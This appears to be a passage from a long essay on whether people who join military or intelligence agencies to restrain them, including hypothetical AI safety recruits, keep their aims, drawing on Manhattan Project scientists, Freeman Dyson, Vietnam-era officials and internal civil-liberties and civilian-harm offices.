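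Brown chose these examples to defend his employer, but they show that people who work in secret can contradict their government, even to say that a rival is less threatening than the government claims. It probably helped that these people were university employees, a protection that a recruit on the Pentagon's payroll would lack. It may also be easier to challenge a missile base than deterrence, on which the whole laboratory depended.

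It is harder to say how far Livermore changed its scientists' beliefs. In a passage quoted by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organization, Gusterson writes that the laboratory reshapes newcomers' beliefs, fears and excitements. But he didn't interview them before they joined, so some may have already believed in deterrence. Donald King, an administrator who quit and joined the antinuclear movement, thought most employees had taken the job for the pay and had never considered its morality much. If he was right, many may have adopted deterrence as a justification only after they started the work.

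### Secrets that should change minds

Some secrets are worth keeping. An agency that published a report from an informant in Beijing could get the informant killed and would receive no more reports. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defense, argues that secrecy also makes advisers more candid, because they can disagree with powerful people in private. A recruit may find it easier to tell a general that an AI system is unsafe in a closed meeting than in public.

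Secret information can also be right when well-informed outsiders are wrong. Rovner (2022) recalls in *Intelligence and War* that American and British agencies bluntly warned about Russia's intentions before it invaded Ukraine, and released details of suspected attempts to invent a pretext. Many outside experts still thought an invasion unlikely. An official who agreed with them until reading the underlying intelligence would have learned something true that they couldn't fully explain to their friends. But the same trust in the classified assessments of Iraq's weapons in 2002 would have badly misled an official.

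Sometimes secret information is reassuring. Around 1960 Ellsberg worked on nuclear war plans because he feared a Soviet surprise attack. Many Americans then thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but in 1961 photographs from secret American satellites showed that it had very few. Someone who saw them had good reason to become less afraid and to think that friends who hadn't seen them were mistaken. Classified tests of AI models could likewise show whether the models have an ability that people fear.

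## What happened to scientists who joined weapons work to prevent something worse?

Late in 1944, American intelligence officers learned that Germany's secret effort to build an atomic bomb had failed. Fear of a German bomb had been American scientists' main reason for pushing the Manhattan Project, the secret program to build one first, according to *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), a memorandum by seven scientists who worked on the project. That fear weakened over the winter and ended with Germany's surrender in May 1945, ten weeks before the first test of an American bomb.

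The atomic bomb scientists are the closest historical parallel to people who join security agencies to reduce AI risk. Many disliked the idea of the bomb but thought it would be worse if someone else had it first. If they had kept the aim of preventing something worse, we would expect some to have stopped work in 1945, or at least to have turned to whatever then seemed most dangerous. A few did, but most kept building the bomb.

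### The physicist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, with the British team in early 1944. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), an essay about his departure, he recalled a dinner in March 1944 with James Chadwick, the head of the British team, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the whole project. Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany, and he felt that Groves was betraying an ally.

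The Danish physicist Niels Bohr added to Rotblat's doubts. Bohr used to come to Rotblat's room at eight in the morning to listen to the BBC news, and sometimes stayed to talk about the arms race he expected after the war. When Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, he asked to go home.

The laboratory's intelligence chief then showed Chadwick a thick file of accusations that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. The file included dates and conversations that Rotblat could easily disprove. The chief conceded that it was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland, and he sailed on Christmas Eve.

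Rotblat wondered why others who had joined because of Germany didn't leave too. Most often they told him they were curious. They wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some were willing to wait until Japan surrendered, because they believed the bomb would save American lives. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these people, the ones with a social conscience, were a minority, and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

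If Rotblat was right, few of the scientists who stayed had changed their values. Some had put off a decision, some were afraid, and some had a new and possibly good reason to stay, which was to end the war with Japan. But he was reporting other people's motives, partly from conversations long after the war.

Rotblat's own story is also less simple than the essay suggests. He acknowledged leaving out personal matters, and said this didn't make them unimportant. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, relays biographer Andrew Brown's argument that Rotblat was to some extent pushed out. French scientists on the project wanted to go home and see their former boss, a known Communist, which alarmed Groves. Chadwick could make his position easier by removing everyone who wasn't British from his team, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. Brown (2025),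 in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the departure far more complicated than Rotblat's account of it, "but no less noble". *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) notes that his papers contradict parts of what he wrote.

Stan Norris pointed out in a comment on Wellerstein's article that Rotblat stayed for about eight months after the dinner with Groves. Another reader replied with a 1998 interview in which Rotblat said he had realized soon after arriving that Germany was unlikely to finish a bomb in time, but couldn't be sure it wouldn't find a shortcut. His worry was reasonable, but it kept the project's most famous dissenter at work for most of a year after he had begun to doubt that he should be there.

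### "It simply was not in the air"

Rotblat had worked in the cyclotron group led by Robert Wilson, an American physicist who had been a pacifist before the war. Decades later, Wilson appeared in the documentary *The Day After Trinity*, whose transcript is in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting. He said he couldn't understand why he hadn't walked out when Germany fell, given everything he believed before, during and after the war. He said leaving "simply was not in the air". He knew of nobody who had left or even suggested it, though he allowed that there might have been someone.

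Rotblat, who was in Wilson's own group, had left. Wilson may have forgotten this, or may have been thinking only of May 1945, five months after Rotblat sailed. But if Wilson believed the cover story, he would have remembered Rotblat as a man who left because he was worried about his wife, not as an example to follow. The security officers' order prevented Rotblat from showing his colleagues that a person could leave on principle.

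The laboratory was also extremely busy. Shortly after the intelligence about Germany came in, the staff began working six-day weeks. Wilson worked most nights until he nearly collapsed. Frank Oppenheimer, a physicist and brother of the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, recalled that most of the enthusiasm for the bomb had come from hatred of fascism in Germany, yet when Germany surrendered "nobody slowed up one little bit". He thought they kept going because they were anxious to make the bomb work, not because they understood what it would mean for the war with Japan. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, reports that Richard Feynman, another Los Alamos physicist, said ruefully that in the rush he forgot to think about why he had joined.

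These men said they hadn't stopped to ask whether they still had a reason to build the bomb. None described being persuaded that it was good. Ellen's Friday afternoon work on her test for hidden abilities lapsed in much the same way.

Wilson did raise the question once. Early in 1945 he put up notices for a meeting on the impact of "the gadget", the laboratory's name for the bomb. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982, he recalled Robert Oppenheimer warning him that Army intelligence would make trouble for him. Wilson held the meeting anyway, in the cyclotron building, and invited Oppenheimer, who came and dominated the discussion.

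Oppenheimer pointed out that governments would soon meet in San Francisco to set up the United Nations. If the bomb was still secret then, they would be planning the peace without knowing about the weapon most likely to destroy it. Wilson and his colleagues also suspected that the military would try to keep the bomb secret after the war unless someone demonstrated it dramatically. They agreed to go back to the laboratory and work as hard as they could to have a bomb ready.

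This was a serious argument, because a secret American bomb might well have been more dangerous than a public one. But the argument had a deadline, and the laboratory missed it. The San Francisco conference opened on April 25, and the delegates signed the United Nations Charter on June 26, almost three weeks before the first test. Wilson didn't mention a second meeting about whether to continue. The group had lost one reason for building the bomb, found another, and kept working after that one no longer applied either. In the interview, Wilson called their conclusion a rationalization.

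The group had also agreed only that someone should demonstrate the bomb, and its members had no control over how. Wilson recalled in the second part of *The Day after Trinity* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting) that he felt so sick when he heard about Hiroshima that he thought he would vomit. He gave up his security clearance after the war. Hiroshima & Nagasaki Remembered reports that he refused all work that required one and helped to organize the Association of Los Alamos Scientists. *Co-operation or Chaos?*, an article he wrote soon after the war, supports his later account of himself. In it, he described reading books about science and society that he might once only have thumbed through. Like the Kansas medical students, he seems to have recovered his ideals once the pressure ended, but by then the bombs had destroyed two cities.

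### What the government wanted the bomb for

The government always had purposes for the bomb besides beating Germany to it. In *Always the Target*, published by the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, the chemist Glenn Seaborg recalled that until Germany surrendered, scientists thought it would be the target. But Byers quotes the minutes of a May 1943 meeting at which the project's Military Policy Committee favored dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet. The committee thought the Japanese were less likely than the Germans to learn much from a bomb that failed to explode.

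Byers also quotes Groves's record of a March 1945 conversation with the under secretary of war. The two agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but not the need to go ahead. Groves added that he had heard no rumors of anyone flinching from using the bomb, and that flinching now would damage the reputations of everybody who had authorized the work.

So Groves may not have changed his aims when Germany surrendered. Many of the scientists had assumed that he shared theirs. A recruit motivated by safety could make the same mistake, building tests to keep AI systems under control while the agency wants those tests mainly so that it can deploy the systems sooner.

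### Seven scientists and a petition

Most of the written objections came from the Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, which had built the first nuclear reactor. On June 2, 1945, its director, Arthur Compton, briefed the staff about the Interim Committee, a group of officials advising the government on the bomb. A seven-member committee chaired by the physicist James Franck finished its report nine days later.

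Franck and colleagues argued that the United States couldn't protect itself by keeping the bomb secret, because other countries might overcome its lead in three or four years. (The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after their report.) If the world could still agree to control atomic weapons, they argued, a surprise attack on Japan might destroy the trust that an agreement would need. The government should instead demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, and might then use it on Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved. If no agreement was possible, they thought the country should delay even a demonstration, because rivals unsure that a bomb worked would start later and more reluctantly. In either case, they thought an early surprise attack on Japan would probably do more harm than good.

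Franck's committee used the argument about delaying rivals to call for restraint, even though that argument focuses on adversaries as much as anything in the Pentagon's AI strategy does. People can evidently learn to think about an enemy's head start, stockpiles and incentives without becoming more eager to attack.

The government took little notice of the report. Franck carried it to Washington, where an aide falsely told him that the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, was out of town, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Compton attached a note complaining that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb might save, but Byers points out that the report did discuss this. Four days later a panel of four scientists, including Compton and Oppenheimer, told the government that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It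 isn't clear that Stimson ever saw the report. Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote most of it, recalled feeling that they were behind "a kind of soundproof wall". A military censor later inked out parts of it, including a full sentence right after the passage saying scientists had built the bomb out of fear of Germany.

Leo Szilard, one of the seven, then tried a petition to put scientists' moral objections on record. He had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and in 1939 he wrote the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged the government to start work on a bomb. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, sent with an early version of the petition, Szilard (1945) reminded colleagues that people blamed ordinary Germans for failing to protest against the Nazis.

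The final version is Szilard (1945), *A Petition to the President of the United States*. Szilard and 69 others at the Chicago laboratory asked President Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless he had made the surrender terms public and Japan had refused them. They accepted that the country might then have to use the bomb "in certain circumstances". *False Dissenters* (2001) argues that historians and others have wrongly described the petitions as unconditional opposition, and the wording of this petition supports that argument. Still, the signers asked for something Truman had not promised. Only two of the Franck committee's seven members, Szilard and J. J. Nickson, signed this version.

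Another 67 people signed at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that produced uranium for the bomb. The petition spread quickly there until the military stopped it, saying it implied the project had a usable weapon. The petition never circulated at Los Alamos.

The petition then went up the chain of command from Szilard to Compton, to the officer Kenneth Nichols and to Groves, who held it until August. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Stimson's assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman read it. Groves also looked for evidence he could use to punish Szilard, and wrote to Winston Churchill's scientific adviser to ask whether Szilard had told the British anything secret.

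Less famous signers had less protection. The government's file contains two lists that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often give the date each person's job ended. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, concludes that officials probably used the lists to retaliate. Few signers kept working on weapons after the war. Many couldn't get a clearance, and others refused on moral grounds. As a result, the next generation of weapons laboratories was less likely to include people like them, which may partly explain why the Livermore scientists of the 1980s seemed so settled in their beliefs.

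### Why did Chicago object and not Los Alamos?

Workload is the obvious explanation. Byers writes that by 1945 the Chicago laboratory had solved its main problems and its staff had time to discuss the world after the war, while Los Alamos was racing to finish the bomb. Los Alamos scientists formed their association only after the bomb was finished, which fits this explanation. But the end of the war also made the bomb public, so they had more freedom to discuss it as well as more time.

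Spare time explains Oak Ridge less well, because at least some people there had urgent work too. One chemist, in a memoir on an Indiana University website, recalls preparing huge quantities of radioactive barium that Los Alamos needed for its detonation tests. But a sixteen-page report takes days to write, much longer than the minute it takes to sign a petition, so spare time is probably a better explanation for why Chicago wrote the documents than for who was willing to sign them.

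Leadership seems to have mattered more. Compton and Oppenheimer both told the government to use the bomb, so their opinions can't explain the difference. But they treated objectors differently. Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics* describes Compton as convinced that scientists should have a large part in the decision. He briefed his staff and passed on a report he disagreed with, though he undermined it in his covering note. Oppenheimer discouraged Wilson's meeting, then attended and helped produce a reason for continuing the work.

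Oppenheimer also kept the petition from spreading at Los Alamos. Eugene Wigner took a copy to Oak Ridge, where people signed it readily. Edward Teller brought one to Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer told him that scientists knew too little about politics to apply that kind of pressure. Teller gave up, and later said he was ashamed of having let Oppenheimer talk him out of it. Teller had a motive to make Oppenheimer look bad, because he had testified against him at a security hearing in 1954. But Wilson, who admired Oppenheimer enormously, told a similar story about the meeting. Los Alamos fits Jones's suspicion that a friendly welcome encourages conformity, since a director whom the scientists feared might have found it harder to reassure them.

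Isolation seems less important than it first appears. Los Alamos was a fenced town in the desert, and censors read the mail, but Wilson traveled to Chicago about once a month to exchange technical news. He heard people there discussing a demonstration and was free to repeat what he had heard when he got back. Lilli Hornig, a Los Alamos chemist, heard about the petition and liked the idea, but thought the military had long since made up its mind. Chicago had restrictions too. The Army ordered scientists there to meet only in twos and threes, but younger ones organized seminars anyway.

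If anything, the rules restricting who knew what should have made scientists at Los Alamos more likely to object than workers at other sites. The scientists knew they were building a bomb, while many workers elsewhere didn't know they were helping to make one and so couldn't have protested its use.

Another possibility is that people object more easily when their own work is further from the weapon. Judging by their job titles, 12 of the 70 Chicago signers worked in biology or health. That is suggestive, but we would need to know how many such people the laboratory employed to tell whether they were more willing to sign than the physicists.

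### Six positions at Bomber Command

The physicist Freeman Dyson had no obvious moment to stop and think, as the Los Alamos scientists had when Germany surrendered. At 19 he became a civilian analyst for RAF Bomber Command, which ran Britain's night raids on German cities. His memoir *Disturbing the Universe* (1979) lists the moral positions he held during the war.

At the start of the war he called himself a follower of Gandhi and opposed all violence. After a year he decided that nonviolence wouldn't work against Hitler, but he was still morally opposed to bombing. A couple of years later he thought bombing was probably necessary to win the war, so he was willing to work for Bomber Command, but he still opposed bombing cities indiscriminately. When he arrived, he found that Bomber Command was doing that, and told himself it was justified because it helped to win the war. A year later he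 concluded that it wasn't really helping, but that he was at least justified in trying to save the lives of the bomber crews. In the last spring of the war he could no longer find any excuses.

This is gradual commitment, in which a person takes a series of small steps and ends up somewhere they would have refused to go all at once. The schoolboy who followed Gandhi would never have agreed to help Bomber Command burn cities, but by 1944 he was already an analyst there and had only to agree to keep doing the job he had done in 1943.

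Dyson's first step may well have been learning. He had good reason to doubt that nonviolence would stop Hitler, and many pacifists reached the same conclusion. His later steps look worse because each time a new fact removed his reason for being there, he found a different reason to stay. He gave up a moral principle when he learned that the bombing was indiscriminate, and then gave up the purpose that had replaced it when he learned that the bombing wasn't working.

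His last reason did have some substance. The analysts studied why crews died, and one of Dyson's colleagues fought to widen the escape hatch on the Lancaster bomber, which was too narrow for many men to get through in time. Someone who had resigned couldn't have done that. But people can find something useful to do in almost any job, so "I can still save the crews" would have justified staying however bad the bombing became.

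The same thing could happen to a recruit in an AI office without anyone planning it. Suppose Ellen's office runs 20 safety tests on each system. If her director proposed cutting them to ten, she would object. Instead, the office cuts the number by about a tenth each year, dropping the tests that have found the least. After seven years fewer than ten remain (20 × 0.9⁷ is about 9.6). Ellen has approved every cut by comparing it with the previous year's list, and she may have been right about several of them. She would notice how much had been cut overall only if she still had the original list and checked it.

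Dyson still found weapons appealing despite knowing about his own wartime record. In the film about Los Alamos, he said he too had felt "the glitter of nuclear weapons", and that scientists who come to them find it irresistible.

### Late memories of a total war

Dyson published his list more than thirty years after the war, and people seldom change their minds in such a neat order. Wilson's accounts of his meeting also differ. In the 1982 interview he thought about twenty people had come, some time between January and April, before Germany surrendered. In the film he put the number at 30 to 50. The Franck Report, the petition and Groves's record of his conversation are better evidence, because people wrote them in 1945, before they knew what would follow. They show that some scientists kept their original concern and redirected it from a German bomb to an arms race. They reveal almost nothing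 about the private thoughts of people who signed nothing.

The men who left memoirs were also unusual. Rotblat shared a Nobel Peace Prize for his campaigns against nuclear weapons, and Wilson went on to direct a major physics laboratory. Both had good reason to reflect publicly on their work. A scientist who thought carefully about the bomb in 1945, decided that it would shorten the war and never regretted it had less reason to do so, and might be harder to find in the record.

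The scientists were also working during a war. American soldiers were dying in the Pacific, an invasion of Japan was due to begin in November, and many of the scientists had relatives or friends in uniform. Wartime Britain directed young scientists into military work, so Dyson could hardly have gone home to study mathematics. AI specialists in a peacetime agency can leave much more easily, which ought to help them reconsider.

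Scientists who joined the Manhattan Project to beat Germany knew on May 8, 1945, that Germany had lost. A recruit who joins the Pentagon because of a race with China is worse off in one respect, because he or she is unlikely to get such a clear signal. Even if the race slows, the evidence will probably be partial, classified and open to argument, and there will always be a newer system that somebody needs to test.

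## What happened to officials who stayed inside to restrain their agencies?

Freeman Dyson's last reason for staying at Bomber Command was that he could at least try to save the crews. Some American officials who doubted the Vietnam War also stayed in their jobs, hoping to prevent a few bad decisions. James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. In his 1968 *Atlantic* article *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, he tried to explain why he and the other doubters had so little effect.

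### "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing"

Thomson thought that colleagues made the doubters feel at home and so had no need to silence them. He called this the "domestication" of dissenters. The most senior example was George Ball, the under secretary of state. When Ball began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam, and they periodically asked him to make his case as the war grew. Thomson assumed that Ball felt good because he had fought for what was right. The others felt good because they had given the case against the war a full hearing before they escalated.

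President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson's boss at the White House called him his "favorite dove", and Thomson admitted that this gave him a considerable sense of dignity and acceptance.

When an official is expected to object at every meeting, each objection can carry less weight. Suppose the director in Ellen's defense AI office ends every review meeting by asking "our safety expert" for the case for delay. Her colleagues know roughly what she will say and have already discounted it. If one system worries her far more than the last ten, she has no easy way to show it. The same warning would probably stop the meeting if it came from the officer who runs the delivery schedule.

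The effectiveness trap helps to explain why doubters didn't object more loudly. Thomson wrote that an official's "effectiveness" is a mysterious mix of training, style and connections, and that the most ominous thing colleagues can whisper is "I'm afraid Charlie's beginning to lose his effectiveness". So officials give way on one issue to keep their influence for the next. Keeping quiet once may be sensible, but a more important decision might always be coming, so the same reasoning applies every time. Thomson saw even rich and famous men, whose place in history was secure, keep quiet to stay close to power.

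Doubters were also useful to the people running the war because they were the best people to calm other doubters. Thomson's senior colleague on East Asia, who had worked on Indochina since 1954, spent three quarters of his working days on public relations, drafting replies to important critics and meeting delegations of outraged Quakers and academics. Thomson dealt with the Women's Strike for Peace. In September 1965 he had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and he fought unsuccessfully to put a question mark after the title.

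Thomson evidently still doubted the war while he was helping to promote it. An agency may not need to change a recruit's views if it can find work the recruit will do while still holding them.

This is one participant's account, and Thomson was guessing at what Ball felt. But it fits Daniel Ellsberg's recollection that hardly any officials believed in the war by then. Thomson also blamed other things, including the purge of the State Department's China experts in the 1950s and the reluctance of senior men to admit their earlier decisions had been wrong. He thought the most underrated cause was exhaustion, which left officials without the time or temperament for new ideas. He ended with a story about Henry Stimson, the secretary of war in 1945, who was asked how to bring peace to the world. Stimson supposedly recommended bringing a few able men who believed in peace to Washington, working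 them until they no longer did, and then replacing them.

### Why so few resign

Thomson noted that a minister who resigns in a parliamentary system can still sit in parliament, while an American official who resigns has no seat in the legislature to return to. The economist Albert Hirschman discussed Thomson's article in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about the choice between leaving an organization that is getting worse ("exit") and complaining from within ("voice"). Hirschman thought that once a doubter has an official role as a doubter, colleagues can predict the objections and discount them. He also thought complaints carry more weight when the person making them might leave.

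Hirschman's explanation for the shortage of resignations is that officials can't escape a policy's consequences by resigning. Unlike a customer who gives up on a bad restaurant, an official who resigns over a war still has to live in the country fighting it. Resigning may even make the consequences worse if the official was holding back something more harmful. This reason for staying becomes stronger as the policy becomes more dangerous.

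If a war would kill a million people and one official's presence lowers the chance of it by one in a thousand, staying saves a thousand lives on average. Resigning to keep a clear conscience then looks self-indulgent. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone can justify staying for a far smaller reduction in risk, and can keep justifying it however badly the agency behaves.

The calculation compares staying with leaving quietly, but an official might instead resign and explain why in public. If that lowered the chance of war by two in a thousand, it would save twice as many lives as staying would. Officials rarely know how much either choice would lower the chance, but they can picture the next meeting much more easily than they can imagine what a resignation would achieve.

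### A civil liberties lawyer among the spies

Ball and Thomson doubted the war on their own initiative, but some agencies now employ internal watchdogs to press for a value that the main mission tends to neglect. Timothy Edgar became one in 2006, when he left the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which defends individual rights, for a new office under the director of national intelligence. Brown University's *Can we have security and privacy in an age of mass surveillance?* (2017) calls him the intelligence community's first deputy for civil liberties.

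At the ACLU, Edgar had used hypothetical examples to argue against new surveillance powers, because the real programs were secret. In *Beyond Snowden* (Brookings, 2017), he recalls hoping that access to the secrets would let him argue for privacy in a way no outsider could.

Edgar's views then changed in two directions. The agencies were doing more than he had feared in his most alarming moments as an activist, including collecting data in bulk and weakening internet security. He was just as surprised by how seriously everyone took the rules. The law professor Geoffrey Stone was similarly surprised in 2013, when President Obama appointed him to a panel reviewing the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. Stone arrived deeply skeptical and found "a high degree of integrity". Because Stone wasn't an NSA employee, his agreement makes it less likely that Edgar had merely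 adopted his colleagues' opinion of themselves. Both men still thought the programs needed reform.

Over seven years, Edgar and a growing team of other watchdogs helped bring the Bush administration's legally doubtful programs under the supervision of Congress and the courts. They also devised new ways to check that staff followed the rules. In 2009 Edgar moved to the White House as the national security staff's first director of privacy and civil liberties. Obama had promised to review the surveillance programs, and Edgar had high hopes. But Obama continued and even expanded them, and his top aides showed little interest in reform.

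Edgar resigned in June 2013. A few days later, newspapers began publishing stories based on documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. Within about two years, much of what Edgar had wanted happened. A federal appeals court ruled that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records was unlawful, and Congress replaced the program. Outside lawyers began to argue for privacy before the secret court that authorizes surveillance. Obama ordered agencies to give some protection to the personal information of foreigners abroad, which no written policy had previously considered. Edgar concluded that Snowden's strategy "proved more effective than mine". He was supposed to act as "a sort of official Snowden", and he said the need for a leak was a failure of leadership that was partly his own.

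Edgar thinks he concentrated too much on whether the agencies were obeying the rules. Most of the rules dated from the 1970s and were meant to prevent spying on Americans. They depended on national borders, which Americans' emails and phone data now crossed all the time. When officials asked him about privacy, everyone assumed they meant Americans' privacy. He still cared about privacy, but his job had narrowed the question to one his colleagues already accepted.

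Edgar still doesn't recommend leaking. Snowden also exposed legitimate programs aimed at China and other rivals, in some cases with no obvious benefit to anyone's privacy. At a talk reported in the Yale Daily News, Edgar argued that the intelligence community was becoming more open before the leaks, and that reform shouldn't depend on "individuals having to blow up the system". Snowden's leak is also a single case, chosen because it worked. Before the stories came out, Snowden's greatest fear was that nothing would change.

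### Useful or ignored

Margo Schlanger, a law professor, ran the civil rights office at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in 2010 and 2011. In *Infiltrate the NSA*, an essay she wrote after the leaks, she calls the habit that Edgar regretted "intelligence legalism". She means that officials learn to ask only "Can we?" when they should also ask "Should we?"

In her main example, a famous act of resistance, Deputy Attorney General James Comey refused in March 2004 to reauthorize a program that collected records of Americans' internet communications. White House aides went to the hospital to get a signature from his boss, John Ashcroft, who was in intensive care. Comey got there first, and Ashcroft refused to sign. The collection paused, but four months later, at the urging of Comey and Ashcroft, the surveillance court approved the same collection under a different legal authority. Judges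 could now supervise it, which was a real gain, but the change did almost nothing for Americans' privacy.

*Offices of Goodness* (Schlanger 2014) presents a general theory of any office that an agency houses to protect a value its mission might lead it to neglect. Schlanger calls that value "Goodness", a deliberately vague label. A police force, for example, has to prevent crime without violating anyone's rights, and officers under pressure to make arrests may neglect those rights. An Office of Goodness can advise the people who run operations but can't overrule them.

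Its staff need operational officials to find them useful, or at least tolerable, or they will stop being invited to meetings. But the more meetings they attend, the more pressure they feel to approve their colleagues' plans. In a 2013 version of the article, Schlanger described the two dangers as "the twin shoals of impotence or capture/assimilation". An AI safety office in a defense agency would face the same problem, because program managers would find ways around an office that objected to every deployment and readily include one known for quick approvals.

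Schlanger lists tools that can give these offices influence. Staff can sit on the working groups that draft policy, and some offices have clearance authority, meaning a document needs their approval before it goes out. Staff can review programs, investigate complaints and train other employees. They can also produce documents and report to Congress, which gives outsiders something to act on. Schlanger thinks outsiders matter most, because both the office's influence and its staff's commitment depend on reinforcement from Congress, the White House, the courts, campaigners or other agencies.

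Secrecy weakens nearly all of this. An ordinary watchdog can bargain by offering or withholding public approval, but it can't publicly approve a program the government hasn't acknowledged. The civil liberties office that the NSA opened in 2014 had a director and six staff, in an agency with hundreds of people checking legal compliance. The office was meant to bring in a different outlook, but the director hired five of the six from inside the NSA, partly because getting an outsider a security clearance can take many months.

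Schlanger wanted the office to have guaranteed access so that it wouldn't be powerless or have to fight to be included. The NSA would have to notify it of any change affecting privacy and let it comment. Staff would assess the risks of large data programs, and each year the NSA would have to tell the office what each surveillance power had contributed to intelligence. The office could then ask whether a program was worthwhile as well as legal.

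Schlanger's remedies for capture rely on people outside the agency. She recommends that staff keep going to events where privacy advocates will ask them harsh questions, and that the office hire some of those advocates. She also says there should be enough jobs elsewhere for people known for defending civil liberties, since an official who can find other work can more easily risk annoying a superior. She admits that classified work makes the first two remedies harder, and that government jobs for such people were extremely scarce.

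The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule was more struck by how much these offices could do. In a review of Schlanger's article for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new scholarship, he pointed out that officials have limited time and attention, and often neglect a value because nobody in the room has thought of it, not because they oppose it. Someone who merely raises the subject can have a large effect. He added that such an office may be helpless against deliberate abuse.

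According to Schlanger's *What's Behind DHS's Abuses*, her old office helped improve policies against sexual abuse in immigration detention. During the first Trump administration, its staff raised the alarm that officials were separating children from their parents at the border without recording where the family members were. In 2025 the second Trump administration moved to close the office along with two others and fire about 300 people, even though a 2007 law required the department to give the office the resources and information it needed. A spokeswoman said the offices often acted as "internal adversaries that slow down operations". Schlanger, who is not neutral about her old office, considers this a fair description of what Congress created it to do.

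### The civilian-harm program

The Pentagon's recent effort to protect civilians is a closer parallel for AI safety staff, because it involved people who questioned military operations from inside. Just Security, an online forum on national security law, traces the effort to press reports of botched airstrikes in Afghanistan and Syria and to campaigners' demands for reform. In August 2022 the Pentagon published a plan with 133 actions under 11 objectives. The Pentagon put specialists in the regional commands to work out who lived near possible targets, and set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for training and research. The staff sometimes acted as a "red team" that argued against a strike.

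The specialists had a good answer to Schlanger's dilemma. They and their supporters argued that a military that knows where civilians are also knows more about where the enemy is, and wastes fewer bombs on the wrong building. Many commanders came to agree. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation, quotes a memo in which leaders at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, wrote that the work was "making us more lethal". Although the argument gives no reason to call off a strike that hits the right target and also kills the family next door, it persuaded people the specialists had no power to command.

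In early 2025 the new defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, asked the top commanders whether they preferred cutting 65% of the program's staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, or abolishing the program. He reportedly expected them to agree that the work was "woke". Nine chose the staff cut, which preserved the most. The leaders of the nuclear and cyber commands asked to keep everything. No commander chose abolition, though the Department of the Army, under a civilian appointee, favored it.

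Hegseth cut the program far more deeply than the commanders had advised. Ismay and Khan reported in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm* that staff at the policy office and the Center learned in March 2025 that both would close. By the time the United States attacked Iran in 2026, the program's staff had fallen from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Central Command had said it needed at least nine of its 16 specialists to function, but it had only one.

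Much of this happened without a formal decision. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that Hegseth hadn't announced one by April 2026, more than a year after officials proposed the changes. The proposals alone stopped the work. One official said their command didn't want to spend resources on a program that might soon change, and the Army stopped funding a database of civilian harm that had been on track to open in October 2025.

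The program also had its own weaknesses. Its steering committee didn't decide which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024, and hiring was slow. By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives and partly completed the rest, but it had finished none by the deadline that September. The program might have been harder to dismantle if it had been a few years older.

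The Center survives because the law requires it, but with nine people instead of 40. Wes Bryant led its assessments of civilian harm until the Pentagon forced him out. He told The Intercept for *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) that the Center exists mainly so the department can say it is following the law. Bryant had blown the whistle on the cuts and has reason to be bitter, but a serving defense official endorsed his account. The remaining staff developed an AI assistant that reportedly cut the time needed to assess the civilians in an area by 97% in an Army exercise. Several units have asked for it, but faster assessments won't help much if nobody has to act on them.

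Most of the specialists left or lost their jobs, and none of this required them to adopt Hegseth's view of civilian protection. An AI safety office could lose its staff the same way under a new secretary, even if it had convinced every general it worked with.

The persuasion still had some effect. In April 2026, after strikes had killed civilians in Yemen and Iran, the Pentagon's head of policy proposed rebuilding the program with 70 full-time staff. The same commanders endorsed the idea, and one official said that without them the program would be "dead". But in September the United States sent no delegation to a NATO headquarters meeting of a multinational group on protecting civilians, an effort it had co-founded (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

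### Successes that nobody can see

People who stay inside can always say that things would have been worse without them. Thomson conceded that matters might have "gotten worse faster" if Ball had kept silent or left sooner. The officials who told 80,000 Hours about harmful policies they had stopped made a similar claim. In Allam (2026), *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, current and former officials say that the Pentagon's civilian-harm policies would almost certainly have reduced how many people were hurt over the previous year.

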